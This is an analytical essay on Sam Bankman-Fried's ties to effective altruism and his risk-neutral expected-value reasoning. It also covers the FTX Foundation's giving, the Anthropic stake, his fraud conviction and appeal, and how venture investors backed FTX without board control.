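Bankman-Fried's parents, both law professors at Stanford, were interested in utilitarianism long before he was born. In an interview released in April 2022, he told 80,000 Hours that he had agreed with the theory as a boy but hadn't done much about it. Factory farming was the first issue that led him to change how he lived. He became a vegetarian while studying physics at MIT, and found the Felicifia forum.

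In 2012 MacAskill, who was about to give a talk nearby, emailed Bankman-Fried to suggest lunch. Fisher (2022) describes the meeting in *Sam Bankman-Fried Has a Savior Complex*, a profile that the venture firm Sequoia Capital published on its website. Fisher writes that they met outside a café in Harvard Square, where MacAskill reasoned that if $2,000 saves a life, $1 million saves 500 people and $1 billion saves half a million. (At the $5,500 per life that effective altruists now quote for bednets, $1 billion would save about 180,000.) According to Fisher, Bankman-Fried replied "Yep. That makes sense," and had found his purpose in life.

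Bankman-Fried remembered his decision to earn to give as more gradual. He had no idea what to do after university, and MacAskill and Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours talked him through several careers. Earning to give appealed to him partly because finance was an obvious field for an MIT physicist and he could try it for a summer. He also asked the Humane League, an animal charity, whether it would rather he worked there or donated, and it preferred the donations.

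Bankman-Fried interned at Jane Street, a New York trading firm, in 2013 and joined the firm after graduating. He gave away about half his salary. Fisher names the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours as the largest recipients, so some of the money went to the two organisations that had recruited him. *Sam Bankman-Fried was an effective altruism evangelist* (Hoffower, 2022) also lists animal welfare groups, and attributes the one-half figure to Bankman-Fried himself.

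By 2017 Bankman-Fried was doing very well at Jane Street. His pay there would probably have reached as much as $75 million a year, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *This Is Effective Altruism?* (2023), which draws on Michael Lewis's biography of him. He left because he thought he could earn more elsewhere. He moved to Berkeley, where the Centre for Effective Altruism had offered him a job as director of business development, and started trading bitcoin before the job began.

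### Where Alameda's staff and money came from

In late 2017, Bitcoin cost more in Japan and South Korea than in the United States. A trader could buy it in America, sell it in Asia and keep the difference, as long as banks kept transferring the money back. The gap was up to 50 per cent in South Korea, but currency controls made the trade almost impossible there. In Japan it was about 10 per cent. Alameda Research was able to start trading there after a Japanese graduate student from the effective altruist network opened an account with a small rural bank that would handle the transfers.

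Bankman-Fried began with $50,000 of his own. At a return of 10 per cent a day, this would have taken about ten weeks to grow to $50 million, and price gaps of this kind tend to close sooner. So he looked for a $50 million loan, and Fisher reports that Jaan Tallinn provided "a good chunk" of it.

Semafor's *Charity-linked money launched Sam Bankman-Fried’s empire* (2022) gives larger and more precise figures, based on documents and people familiar with the loans. Tallinn lent Alameda $110 million worth of ether. Luke Ding, a former currency trader who had turned to philanthropy, lent it $6 million in January 2018. The interest rate was 43 per cent. Nishad Singh, an early Alameda employee, remembered the rate as 50 per cent and told Lewis it was "a shark loan". Fisher's $50 million was the amount Bankman-Fried first set out to raise, so Alameda may have borrowed more later.

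The interest rate looks less strange when compared with the possible returns from the trade. A year's interest on $50 million at 43 per cent is $21.5 million, which a firm making 10 per cent a day on the $50 million would earn in under five days. The lenders also had reason to charge a lot, because Alameda was a few months old and dealt with exchanges that sometimes refused to return deposits. If a borrower either repays in full with interest at that rate or loses everything, the lender can expect to profit only when the chance of losing everything is below about 30 per cent. Still, these were hard terms for loans between people who all meant to give the money away, and Lewis was struck by how ruthlessly they bargained.

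Bankman-Fried also hired his first 15 employees from among effective altruists, and they worked around the clock in a 600-square-foot flat. Lewis explains that cryptocurrency is easy to steal, so Bankman-Fried wanted employees he could trust, and he thought a shared commitment to giving would make them trustworthy. Singh, who left Facebook to join, told Fisher, "This thing couldn't have taken off without EA." Fisher also reports that half of Alameda's profits were going to charities the movement approved of.

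Semafor goes further and calls Bankman-Fried a creation of effective altruism. By its account, the idea for Alameda came out of conversations among effective altruists, and co-founder Tara Mac Aulay, who had run the Centre for Effective Altruism, was trading cryptocurrency before he was. The founders also approached cryptocurrency investors outside the movement, but none took them seriously. Semafor's description seems fair for 2017 and 2018 but fits the later years less well, when most of the money came from venture firms and customers with no connection to the movement.

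### The split of 2018

Alameda was badly run from the start. According to Semafor, it lost track of millions of dollars, recorded some losses as profits and destroyed money through mistakes in simple transfers. On 22 March 2018 Ding visited Alameda's office in Berkeley and told Bankman-Fried that he and Tallinn were calling in most of their loans, with interest.

Tallinn has given a milder explanation. He told Semafor by email that he had never heard of any mismanagement, and that he called in his loans mainly because Bankman-Fried seemed to have found other financing. Ding may have had worries that Tallinn did not share. In both accounts, the lenders wanted their money back within months, so Tallinn's role in Alameda was large but brief, and these loans do not make him a backer of FTX's later growth.

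Mac Aulay and several colleagues resigned in April, and about half the staff left. She later wrote that she and her colleagues had left "in part due to concerns over risk management and business ethics", as Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* (2022) reported. Some of those who left took their complaints to the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism and tried to have Bankman-Fried removed as Alameda's leader. The trustees considered the allegations and did nothing. MacAskill spoke to Bankman-Fried about the allegations and did not think they were serious. Bankman-Fried sat on the board of the Centre's American arm until 2019.

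The trustees did not run Alameda, and a quarrel inside a young company is hard to judge from outside. FTX did not exist yet, so nobody could have warned them about its customers' money. But the Centre's own former chief executive was among those complaining of weak controls and poor ethics. After FTX's bankruptcy, its new chief executive, John J. Ray III, wrote that he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls".

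In May 2018, Bankman-Fried reviewed the episode in a spreadsheet, putting dollar figures on the "grief effect" each employee had suffered and on what the movement had lost when people left their previous jobs to join him. He concluded that Alameda's net impact on the world had been close to neutral.

### Expected value and the decision to start FTX

The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. A 50 per cent chance of $100 has an expected value of $50. A risk-averse person prefers a certain $50 to that gamble, while a risk-neutral person is indifferent between them and would take the gamble if the prize rose to $101.

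Most people are sensibly risk-averse with money they plan to spend on themselves, because the first million changes a person's life far more than the tenth. Bankman-Fried argued that this reason doesn't apply to money given away, because saving a second child's life is worth as much as saving the first. "More good is more good," he told 80,000 Hours. On this view, an altruist should be risk-neutral and, since most people choose careers cautiously, should usually take far more risk than feels natural.

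He applied this to FTX in 2019. He thought there was at least an 80 per cent chance of building a better exchange than the existing ones, but he had no idea how to attract users, and he put the chance of any success at 20 per cent. That made him the most optimistic person in the company. The largest exchanges were making perhaps $2 billion a year, and a fifth of that is $400 million. He lowered the figure to something like $100 million a year because even a successful FTX might not become the biggest. That was enough for him to go ahead, although he expected to fail.

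This was a reasonable bet. Alameda was already making money, so failure would have wasted some of its profits and a lot of his work, but would not have ruined him. In 2019 he was also one of many donors.

He also argued that it should not matter who gets the credit. He asked Fisher to picture himself as one of a thousand similar people, all trying to help. A starving child does not care which of them succeeds, he said, so it is vain to mind that you personally might end up having done nothing. He was relaxed about the consequences for individuals, and told the Dwarkesh Podcast that people trying to help the world would end up overrepresented among "the most and maybe least successful".

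His reasoning works as long as the thousand people take separate, modest risks. Suppose each stakes $1 million once on a double-or-nothing bet with a 51 per cent chance of winning. About 510 of them win, and the group's $1 billion becomes roughly $1.02 billion, with very little uncertainty. The group can safely be risk-neutral even when each member faces a real chance of losing everything. This is no longer safe if one member holds a large part of the group's money, or if they are all betting on the price of cryptocurrency.

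### Cowen's game

Tyler Cowen took the argument to its extreme in *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*, an episode of Conversations with Tyler recorded on 6 January 2022. He asked whether someone who wants the greatest total happiness should be risk-neutral about the welfare of the whole world. Bankman-Fried said yes, and that he felt very strongly about it. Cowen then asked whether he would play, and keep playing, a game with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance of everything disappearing.

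Bankman-Fried accepted the bet on the condition that the second Earth was a true addition, not a planet that people would eventually have settled anyway. If the same game were played with money, each bet would multiply the average outcome by 1.02, because the player has a 51 per cent chance of doubling the stake and otherwise loses it.

| Bets in a row | Average outcome, as a multiple of the start | Chance of having anything left | Multiple if every bet wins |
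|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 51% | 2 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 3.5% | 32 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 0.12% | 1,024 |
| 20 | 1.49 | 0.00014% | 1,048,576 |

A donor who starts with $1 billion and makes ten such bets has an average outcome of $1.22 billion. The donor ends up with nothing in about 839 cases out of 840, and with about $1 trillion in the remaining one. The average is correct, but it is not a possible outcome. Even if the thousand small donors each make ten bets, there is a 30 per cent chance that they all lose everything.

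Cowen asked whether this would "St. Petersburg paradox you into nonexistence". He was referring to an eighteenth-century puzzle about a coin game that has infinite expected value but that nobody would pay much to play. Bankman-Fried answered "Not necessarily" and said it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

That is true for a player who decides beforehand to stop after a set number of rounds, however many. But a risk-neutral player never has a reason to stop, because one more bet always raises the average, and a player who never stops is certain to lose everything. People who use expected value to guide ordinary decisions can reasonably take this as a sign that it breaks down in extreme ones, but Bankman-Fried did not. When Cowen asked which implications of utilitarianism he would refuse to accept, he named none and said only that the theory became confusing when infinite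 amounts of happiness were involved.

### Diminishing returns

The practical dispute was about how much risk to take with donations. Rob Wiblin, who had interviewed Bankman-Fried for 80,000 Hours, wrote in the episode's description that a donor should prefer a 10 per cent chance of giving $15 billion to a certain $1 billion, and called this approach "totally rational". The expected value of the gamble is $1.5 billion. After FTX collapsed, Wiblin withdrew the phrase in *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving* (2022) and said he would lean towards the certain $1 billion.

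Donors fund the best projects first, so later money does less good. The gamble is worth taking only if a dollar of the $15 billion does, on average, at least two-thirds as much good as a dollar of the certain $1 billion. This depends on how much other people are giving. Wiblin notes that the method 80,000 Hours uses to compare problems implies that, other things equal, each doubling of a field's money does about the same amount of good. If other donors have $5 billion for the field, the certain gift achieves 0.26 of a doubling and the gamble 0.20 on average, so the certain gift is better. If they have $20 billion, the figures are 0.070 and 0.081, and the gamble is slightly better.

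This is awkward for Bankman-Fried, who cared most about small fields, but he told Wiblin that donors could spend billions of dollars a year, and at least $100 billion in all, before running out of good things to fund. He thought pandemic work alone could use about $10 billion, including $1 billion or $2 billion for a centre to detect new diseases, and politics perhaps another $1 billion every two years. He was much less sure about AI, which he called "more of a thinking thing than a money thing" unless safety turned out to depend on buying enormous amounts of computing power.

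A commenter on Wiblin's post thought the gamble was probably right, because the certain gift would be better only if the last of the $15 billion did no more than about a third as much good as the first, and AI companies might one day need tens of billions. Wiblin agreed that there was a case for either choice at that scale. For small sums, he would prefer a 10 per cent chance of $15 million to a certain $1 million, because $15 million would hardly change the total going to the problems he cares about.

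So the theory suited Bankman-Fried far better in 2019 than in 2022. By 2022, a listener could suggest to Wiblin that Bankman-Fried held a third of all the money committed to effective altruism, and the loss of that fortune would be a disaster for the fields that depended on it.

### Harm to other people

Wiblin pointed out that a donor's losses can go well below zero, whereas the simple version of the argument assumes that a donor who loses is only back at zero. Once a foundation exists, people leave jobs and start organisations in the expectation that it will keep funding them, and if the money vanishes they are left with half-finished work. Other donors may not be able to step in, because their fortunes often fall in the same recession. A failed business can also hurt people who never agreed to the gamble.

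Wiblin did not ask Bankman-Fried about this in the 80,000 Hours interview, and later said he regretted not asking. Bankman-Fried probably would have said that harm to others belongs in the calculation. He said something very similar when Wiblin asked about his career. If acting on your theory makes people angry, and their anger has bad effects, you should count those effects.

Counting the harm that a loss does to other people makes a big difference when the odds are close. Suppose someone has a 51 per cent chance of gaining $1 billion for charity and a 49 per cent chance of losing the same amount. The bet is worth $20 million on average. If losing also does more than about $41 million of damage to other people, the bet is a bad one even for someone who is risk-neutral. Gamblers left to estimate that damage themselves are likely to guess low, and ordinary rules against gambling with other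 people's money guard against this.

### What the FTX Foundation paid for

Bankman-Fried told 80,000 Hours that he had given away between $50 million and $100 million. He had given without a formal foundation for about a year and a half. The largest share had gone to lobbying American governments to spend more on pandemic preparation. One recipient was Guarding Against Pandemics, and he told Cowen that his brother was heavily involved in it. He was also the second-largest public donor to Joe Biden's 2020 campaign, and his main regret about that donation was that he hadn't given more.

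FTX itself promised 1 per cent of its trading fees to charity and matched up to $10,000 a day of its users' donations. In June 2022 Bankman-Fried signed the Giving Pledge, as Moskovitz and Tuna had done. According to Hoffower, he planned to keep 1 per cent of his earnings, or at least $100,000 a year.

Nick Beckstead, who had spent years at Open Philanthropy, ran the new foundation, and MacAskill was an unpaid adviser to its longtermist arm, the Future Fund. The Future Fund said it would give at least $100 million in 2022 and hoped to give up to $1 billion. Its unusually broad list of ideas included building early-warning systems for new diseases, finding talented young people in poor countries, starting a newspaper with higher standards of accuracy, polling experts on important questions and founding a university. Bankman-Fried was also looking at nuclear security, because the MacArthur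 Foundation, a large American charity, was withdrawing from the field and the groups it had supported might not survive the loss of funding.

Bankman-Fried wanted to be able to give $100 million to a project without anything like proof that it would work, and said he could imagine half a dozen things that might deserve $1 billion within two years. He expected to have trouble finding people to run the projects, and thought many good ideas never happened because founders and funders were waiting for each other. The foundation therefore planned to advertise what it wanted, help with paperwork and sometimes start projects itself.

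The fund's most distinctive method was regranting, in which it would give money to people in the community to pass on to projects they chose. A regrantor would have full discretion over the whole sum, whereas Open Philanthropy's programme officers had full discretion over only about a tenth of their budgets. Bankman-Fried hoped regrantors would find projects his own staff would never see. When a listener worried that people would avoid annoying such a large donor, he offered regranting as an answer and also promised to pay critics to explain where he was wrong. Regranting spread the decisions among more people, but all the money still came from one fortune, so if that fortune disappeared, every project the regrantors chose would lose its funding at the same time.

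His views on AI were more cautious than those of many people he funded. He thought it might well be the world's most important problem, but he disliked most of the approaches he had seen. He would have doubted anyone who put the chance of transformative AI ever arriving above 80 per cent. He did not believe that researchers would just discover a "safe" version and switch it on. He worried more about which laboratory would build transformative AI first, since its choices might be locked in for a long time. He said the foundation had begun to fund AI safety work, and that he would spend much of his fortune within weeks if a crisis required it.

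Donations fell short of the plans. Lewis describes a meeting in the Bahamas where Bankman-Fried's lieutenants discussed giving $300 million in 2022 and as much as $1 billion in 2023. By September 2022 the FTX Foundation had given $160 million, according to Forbes figures quoted by Sempere, who guessed that 50 to 80 per cent of it, or $80 million to $128 million, went to longtermist causes, which include AI. Fortune's *FTX bankruptcy puts charitable donations in doubt* (2022) puts the total at $190 million, but this includes related nonprofits funded mostly by Bankman-Fried and other FTX executives. Bankman-Fried had told Wiblin there was a less than 10 per cent chance that he would give away less than $1 billion in his lifetime.

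### The Anthropic shares

Bankman-Fried's largest payment to an organisation concerned with AI risk was an investment in Anthropic, the AI company that Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI staff had founded in 2021. In April 2022 he and other FTX executives led a $580 million funding round for the company. FTX put in $500 million, about three times what its foundation had given in total by September.

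The investment in Anthropic fitted Bankman-Fried's view that careful laboratories should reach powerful AI before careless ones, and it funded the kind of computing power that he had said might matter. Anthropic used the money to build and study AI models. But Anthropic is a for-profit company, and FTX received shares that it could keep or sell. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, by contrast, gave it influence and a board seat but nothing it could sell.

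FTX's bankruptcy estate sold its Anthropic shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, $800 million more than FTX had paid, according to EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026). The shares have since risen enormously in value, benefiting buyers such as Jane Street, Bankman-Fried's first employer. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*, reported the firm's likely gain in November 2026, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public.

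The $500 million therefore does not count as part of Bankman-Fried's giving to AI safety, though it may well have influenced the field more than any of his gifts did.

### Whose money it was

A jury in New York convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023. Alameda had been spending money that FTX's customers had deposited to trade with. At the sentencing in March 2024, Judge Lewis Kaplan said that Bankman-Fried knew Alameda was using customer funds for risky investments, political contributions and property in the Bahamas. *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (Cowen, 2024) reproduces live reports that quote the judge as saying, "The funds were not his to use." Kaplan also brought up Cowen's game, calling Bankman-Fried a man willing to flip a coin over the continued existence of life on Earth. He sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison.

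The argument for risk-neutral giving concerns what donors should do with their own money. It does not by itself justify theft, and many people who found it persuasive never stole anything. Much of the money Bankman-Fried risked belonged to customers who had not chosen to risk it this way and who, as ordinary savers and traders, had good reason to be risk-averse.

Bankman-Fried appealed, arguing among other things that he could have repaid customers in full. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction on 12 June 2026, the same week he applied for a presidential pardon, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). The judges also upheld an order to forfeit $11 billion. According to Law360's *2nd Circ. Backs Bankman-Fried's 25-Year Fraud Conviction*, they found that his claim about repaying customers did not matter, given the strong evidence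 that he had taken part in the fraud.

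## How venture firms courted Bankman-Fried

Effective altruists lent Alameda its first capital, but venture firms bought the shares in FTX, at prices that made Bankman-Fried a billionaire on paper. Most of this money came between July 2021 and January 2022, from firms with no obvious connection to effective altruism. Yet Sequoia Capital, one of the most successful of these firms, hired the writer Adam Fisher to profile Bankman-Fried, and the profile presented effective altruism as a reason to trust him with money.

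### Race Capital's memo of 2019

FTX first sold shares to outside investors in the summer of 2019, when it had ten employees and was seeking $8 million. One buyer was Race Capital, a small venture firm. Two of its partners, Chris McCann and Edith Yeung, explained the investment in a memo dated 24 July 2019, which Race Capital (2021) published two years later.

McCann and Yeung thought FTX could become the leading exchange for cryptocurrency derivatives, contracts that let people bet on a coin's price without owning the coin. The market leader, BitMEX, was under investigation, and customers were pulling their money out. FTX's daily trading had reached $300 million about five weeks after its trial run. The team's speed and its experience at firms such as Jane Street and Google also impressed the partners. In the memo, they compared Bankman-Fried to Vitalik Buterin because both men loved what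 they were building, which for Bankman-Fried meant trading, but they did not mention charity.

Alameda was one risk for Race Capital in backing FTX. A new exchange needs a market maker, a firm always ready to buy and sell so that other customers can trade, and Alameda would do this for FTX. Other trading firms had told Race Capital that they hesitated to use an exchange whose owners also traded on it. Race Capital invested anyway. By July 2021, the earliest investors' shares were worth more than 100 times what they had paid. McCann still described the investment in commercial terms in Blockworks' *Sam Bankman-Fried Out to Win Whole Crypto Market, Early FTX-Backer says*. He said he had given Bankman-Fried a decent chance of winning the derivatives market but had not foreseen that he might win all of crypto.

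### Asking for $20 billion

By 2021 FTX was profitable and could have managed without investors, but it lacked a reputation outside cryptocurrency. Ramnik Arora, a former Facebook product manager, was the main executive besides Bankman-Fried who dealt with investors, according to The Information. He thought people decide what is credible "by association", and Bankman-Fried had few useful associations. Saloi (2024) collected the passages of Michael Lewis's biography in which Arora describes how they tried to gain some.

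Their pitch was about growth and licences. Crypto trading had reached $200 billion a day, compared with $600 billion for stocks worldwide, and the gap was closing. FTX had become the fifth-largest crypto exchange in 18 months. It was prioritising licences and, they said, was the only exchange that had not yet offended American regulators. Once licensed in the United States, it could also trade shares and challenge the New York Stock Exchange. "We're going to be the credible party," said Arora, whose summary of the pitch does not mention effective altruism.

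FTX needed money from famous investors to look credible, but those investors wanted evidence that it was credible before they invested. Jump Trading, a trading firm, offered to invest at a valuation of $4 billion. Bankman-Fried asked for $20 billion, and Jump said it would be interested at that price if he could find other investors who were. Another fund told him to fill in whatever valuation he liked, then backed out after he wrote $20 billion. The British firm Hedosophia agreed to $20 billion but withdrew when crypto prices dropped. Arora had already noticed that Hedosophia's people did not know FTX had an American business. A man from Blackstone, the investment firm, said $20 billion was too high and offered to invest at $15 billion. Bankman-Fried invited him to bet $1 billion on the price falling, but the man declined.

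Bankman-Fried treated Paradigm, a cryptocurrency investment firm, similarly. *Emails show how Bankman-Fried toyed with Paradigm VCs, who had misgivings* (Roberts, 2023) describes messages from April 2021 in which he suggested that Paradigm was behind rumours of a $12 billion valuation. He wrote that he would rather raise no money than accept that figure, and that plenty of others were happy with $20 billion. Matt Huang, a co-founder of Paradigm, denied starting the rumours and told him that "everyone loves you". The round closed in July at a valuation of $18 billion, roughly 18 times FTX's revenue that year of about $1 billion.

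### Sequoia's Friday afternoon call

Sequoia came to FTX late. According to Fisher's profile, two of its partners, Michelle Bailhe and Alfred Lin, started looking closely at cryptocurrency when the pandemic began. Lin, who had studied statistics and the pricing of derivatives, was impatient with predictions that crypto would replace money or decentralise the web. He said those things might happen one day, but people were actually using crypto for trading, and an exchange was the business that would make "tons of money" from it.

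Bailhe spent months studying exchanges full time, meeting every founder who would see her and mapping the market. Some exchanges had trouble with regulators and others had already gone public, which left FTX. She liked Bankman-Fried's background because a former trader at a top firm was the kind of customer a good exchange should please. She also pointed out that both his parents were lawyers, and believed he would expand in America "not by asking forgiveness, but by asking permission". His parents' profession was weak evidence for that, and FTX had based itself offshore so that it could offer the trading tools it wanted.

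Bailhe and Lin had never contacted Bankman-Fried because they assumed he didn't need investors. When they heard in the summer of 2021 that FTX was selling shares, they hastily arranged a video call with Sequoia's partners for 4 p.m. on a Friday in July. Bailhe told her colleagues to cancel their other plans. Lin asked the final question, about FTX's long-term vision. Bankman-Fried said he wanted people to be able to do anything with their next dollar inside FTX, including buying bitcoin, sending money to a friend abroad or buying a banana.

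The partners wrote to each other in the chat window. One wrote "I LOVE THIS FOUNDER," another "I am a 10 out of 10," and a third "YES!!!" Arora, who sat ten feet from Bankman-Fried, walked over to congratulate him and found that he had been playing the video game League of Legends throughout the meeting.

By Fisher's account, the partners were excited by the size of the market, which in this vision included everyone on Earth. They had very little time to check whether FTX could deliver it. The first Friday of that month was 2 July, and *Crypto exchange FTX valued at $18 billion after funding from SoftBank* (Ossinger, 2021) reported the finished round on 21 July, so Sequoia went from its first conversation with Bankman-Fried to a completed investment in under three weeks. Bailhe had done serious work on the industry before that first conversation, but had never spoken to him.

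### The rounds and the main stakes

FTX raised $900 million in the July round, its Series B. Besides Sequoia and Paradigm, the investors included the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank, the venture arm of the rival exchange Coinbase, and the family of the hedge fund manager Paul Tudor Jones. In October FTX sold another $420.69 million of shares to 69 investors. Fisher calls this the "meme round", since 420 is slang for cannabis and 69 is a sexual joke. A third round in January 2022 raised $400 million at a valuation of $32 billion, according to TRPlane, a finance site. FTX US, the separate American company, was valued at $8 billion and had many of the same shareholders, according to Newcomer, a venture capital newsletter.

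| Investor | Amount | What it bought |
|---|---|---|
| Paradigm | $278 million | Shares in FTX and FTX US |
| Temasek | $275 million | About 1% of FTX and 1.5% of FTX US |
| Sequoia | $213.5 million | Shares in FTX and FTX US |
| SoftBank | Just under $100 million | Shares in FTX |

These four investors supplied more than two fifths of the total, which Clark puts at roughly $2 billion in *FTX’s VC Backers That Lost the Most*. Clark also lists the investment firm Tiger Global and the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, so some of the money came from Canadian teachers' pension savings. The government of Singapore owns Temasek. Sequoia invested through two funds. The larger share, $150 million, came from a fund for fast-growing companies and was less than 3 per cent of what that fund's limited partners had committed, according to Mollman (2022) in *VC giant Sequoia writes down $214 million investment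 in FTX to zero*.

Lewis writes that about 150 venture firms invested a total of $2.3 billion for roughly 6 per cent of FTX. Those figures cannot all be right, because they imply a valuation of $38 billion, higher than in any of the company's funding rounds. At the reported prices, investors in the three rounds would have paid $1.72 billion for about 8 per cent of FTX, and the rest of the $2.3 billion probably went into FTX US. Either way, the new investors together held less than a tenth of the company.

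### Investing without a board seat

None of these firms got a seat on FTX's board or any other formal control. Lewis writes that all of them gave in when Bankman-Fried refused. MacLellan (2022) reports in *Investor Chamath Palihapitiya once advised Sam Bankman-Fried to form a board* that when FTX failed, its directors were Bankman-Fried and two employees, who held no meetings. Antigua and Barbuda, where FTX was legally based, requires only one director. About half of American private companies also have no independent directors, though few of them hold billions of dollars for customers.

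Some investors asked for a board. Palihapitiya's firm, Social Capital, sent FTX a two-page list of three suggestions, the first of which was to form a board. He recalled that an FTX employee phoned back and swore at them. Huang testified at Bankman-Fried's trial in October 2023 that he too had pushed for one. According to Blockworks' *Sam Bankman-Fried trial live updates*, Bankman-Fried resisted giving investors seats and mentioned a board only as a vague future plan. Lee's *In SBF Trial Paradigm Investor Huang Says All $278 Million Lost* reports that Huang said yes when the defence lawyer next asked whether Paradigm had invested without a board.

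Arjun Balaji, Huang's colleague, had written to Bankman-Fried in April 2021 about another danger, which he called "value leakage". If FTX could earn $100 million in a year but gave Alameda trading advantages that cost it $40 million, an investor with 1 per cent of FTX would have a claim on $600,000 instead of $1 million, while Bankman-Fried, who controlled both companies, would get the missing money back through Alameda. FTX's own token, FTT, could similarly drain value from the shares. Balaji was right to be suspicious of Alameda, but he was then worried about Paradigm's share of the profits, and the customers' deposits were in far greater danger.

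Paradigm most admired FTX's liquidation engine. A trader who puts up $100 and borrows $900 can buy $1,000 of bitcoin. If the price falls by 10 per cent, the trader's $100 is gone, and someone else has to bear any further loss. A liquidation engine prevents this by selling early, perhaps after a fall of 8 per cent, when $20 is left. FTX told Paradigm that its engine was the best in the industry, but not that it had exempted Alameda. The exemption endangered customers because Alameda's losses on a bad bet could far exceed its own money. Huang testified that customers' deposits are "sacred" and that knowing how Alameda was using them would have concerned him.

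In its *FTX Statement and FAQs* (2022), Temasek says it also asked about Alameda and received contractually binding assurances that the two companies were properly separate. It had spent eight months on its checks and skipped the July round because it had not finished them. But a contractual promise mostly gives an investor grounds to sue if it is broken, while a board could have sent in accountants to see whether FTX was keeping it. Temasek says that a holder of 1 per cent does not usually get a board seat, which is true and was part of the problem. About 150 firms shared the purchase, with an average stake of around $15 million, and a firm that insisted on a board could expect to lose its place to another investor.

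FTX also gave investors poor information. Bankman-Fried approached them with messy and incomplete Excel files, Fortune (2022) reported, although Temasek did review an audited financial statement. Other investors asked for samples of FTX's internal controls, the routine checks that stop employees from losing or misusing money. "We didn't have any," an executive told Lewis, in a passage quoted by the blog Falltide.

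Instead, the investors could draw reassurance from one another. Jump had wanted other investors to join before it would pay the higher price, and Temasek interviewed other investors when it checked FTX. Customers in turn relied on the investors. One customer, Juilliard, testified that he had trusted FTX partly because he thought major venture firms would not commit hundreds of millions without checking the books. He called their money "a vote of confidence", according to Fortune (2023). Arora had been right that credibility comes by association, but hardly any of these investors and customers had looked at where the deposits were.

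### Effective altruism in Sequoia's profile

Sequoia published Fisher's profile on 22 September 2022, seven weeks before the bankruptcy, and took it down in November. The economist Paul Romer counted seven uses of "effective altruism" in it and another 34 of "EA". In *EA, FTX, and SBF*, he presumes that Sequoia wanted to reassure potential investors while FTX was desperate for cash. That may explain the timing, but Fisher had spent his week at FTX in the spring, so Sequoia must have planned the piece months earlier, and as a shareholder it could benefit from flattering publicity at any time.

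The profile first presents effective altruism as the founder's motive, explaining why someone who drove a Corolla and napped on a beanbag wanted to be one of the richest people in the world. This motive also suited the story Sequoia would want to tell about growth. Many founders slow down once they are rich, but one who means to give everything away has a reason to keep going, and his shareholders would profit from that. When Fisher asked whether he would be the first trillionaire, Bankman-Fried said that donations would still do significant good at a trillion dollars, though $5 trillion might be too much. Bailhe thought he had "a real chance" of getting to a trillion.

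Fisher called the effective altruism community Bankman-Fried's "secret weapon" because of the help, staff and capital it had given Alameda. He left out the 2018 split, so a reader would have thought that the people who knew Bankman-Fried best had stayed with him. The profile also cites his backing for Anthropic as proof that he put money behind his beliefs, without mentioning that FTX had received shares in return.

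Near the end, Fisher used altruism as a reason to trust Bankman-Fried with money. He asked what FTX's competitive advantage was and answered, "Ethical behavior." He wrote that Bankman-Fried was a utilitarian inspired by the philosopher Peter Singer, in an industry full of libertarians inspired by Robert Nozick. Fisher called himself a Nozick man but said that as a banker he would choose "SBF, hands-down."

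Fisher's comparison can just as easily support the opposite conclusion. Nozick argued that nobody may violate people's rights, including their property rights, even to bring about a greater total good. A banker who believed this would leave customers' deposits alone whatever good he could do with them. Utilitarians have no such absolute rule. Most still think a banker should never touch deposits, because the consequences of banks doing so are terrible, but that restraint depends on the banker weighing the consequences honestly. Fisher reports, with admiration, that Bankman-Fried accepted no limit on following his philosophy to its logical end.

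The profile also describes Bankman-Fried's belief that he should look for a path on which he would be "a coin toss away from going totally bust". A venture firm owns shares in many companies, expects several to fail and makes its money on the few that succeed, so Sequoia could lose its whole stake in FTX with little effect on the firm. Someone with their savings on the exchange would get no share of the winnings if his bets succeeded. Fisher used Bankman-Fried's appetite for risk to argue both for buying FTX's shares and for keeping money there, but it was a fair argument only for buying the shares.

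Bailhe and Lin talk only about trading, regulation and the founder's talent. Fisher makes the moral argument, in the first person, and admits that much of it was gut feeling. But Sequoia cannot entirely disown that argument, because it chose Fisher and published the piece on its own website.

### Did altruism draw the investors?

What investors wrote before FTX collapsed is the best evidence, since afterwards they had reason to present themselves as hard-headed. Race Capital's memo contains nothing about altruism, and neither do the Paradigm emails, as far as Roberts describes them. Investors' later explanations were similar. Huang told the court about FTX's fast-growing market share, as Fortune (2023) reported, and about its liquidation engine, according to the crypto news site Unchained. Temasek wanted an exchange that earned fees whichever coins people traded. It took FTX's readiness to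 answer questions as a sign that FTX's managers would do business "in the right way". This was a judgement of character, but Temasek based it on how the managers discussed regulation.

Bankman-Fried did not always tell investors about his altruist connections. Before FTX existed, the venture investor Alexander Pack considered investing in Alameda and wanted to know who had financed it. The lenders were wealthy effective altruists, but Bankman-Fried would not name them. Pack told Fortune (2022) that Bankman-Fried did not want the two sides to talk, because the lenders might ask for their money back if they learned he was looking for venture funding, and that he proposed keeping the search secret from them. Pack took this as a warning about how Bankman-Fried might treat other investors.

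Anthony Scaramucci, who runs the investment firm SkyBridge Capital, is the clearest example of a financier evidently impressed by Bankman-Fried's apparent selflessness. He said that Bankman-Fried had seemed "less affected by material wealth" than other people and appeared to be trying to do something transformative. CryptoSlate reported that Scaramucci sold him part of SkyBridge and introduced him to senior figures in the Middle East. But Bankman-Fried was the investor in that deal, so it does not show why anyone bought shares in FTX.

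Bankman-Fried's altruism may also have attracted investors indirectly, through the press. In August 2021 The Generalist (2021), a newsletter read by investors, complained that every article about him said he was young and rich, slept on a beanbag and cared about the world. Anyone thinking of investing that year would have come across this story, and Arora believed that people who would not trust a new exchange might trust a founder they felt they knew. The newsletter took the altruism to be sincere but warned readers not to turn the company into a crusade: "FTX is a business, and it is run by a businessman." One crypto investor, clearly not attracted by the prospect of ethical behaviour, told the newsletter that FTX would probably face penalties from regulators at some point and that this would make almost no difference to its prospects.

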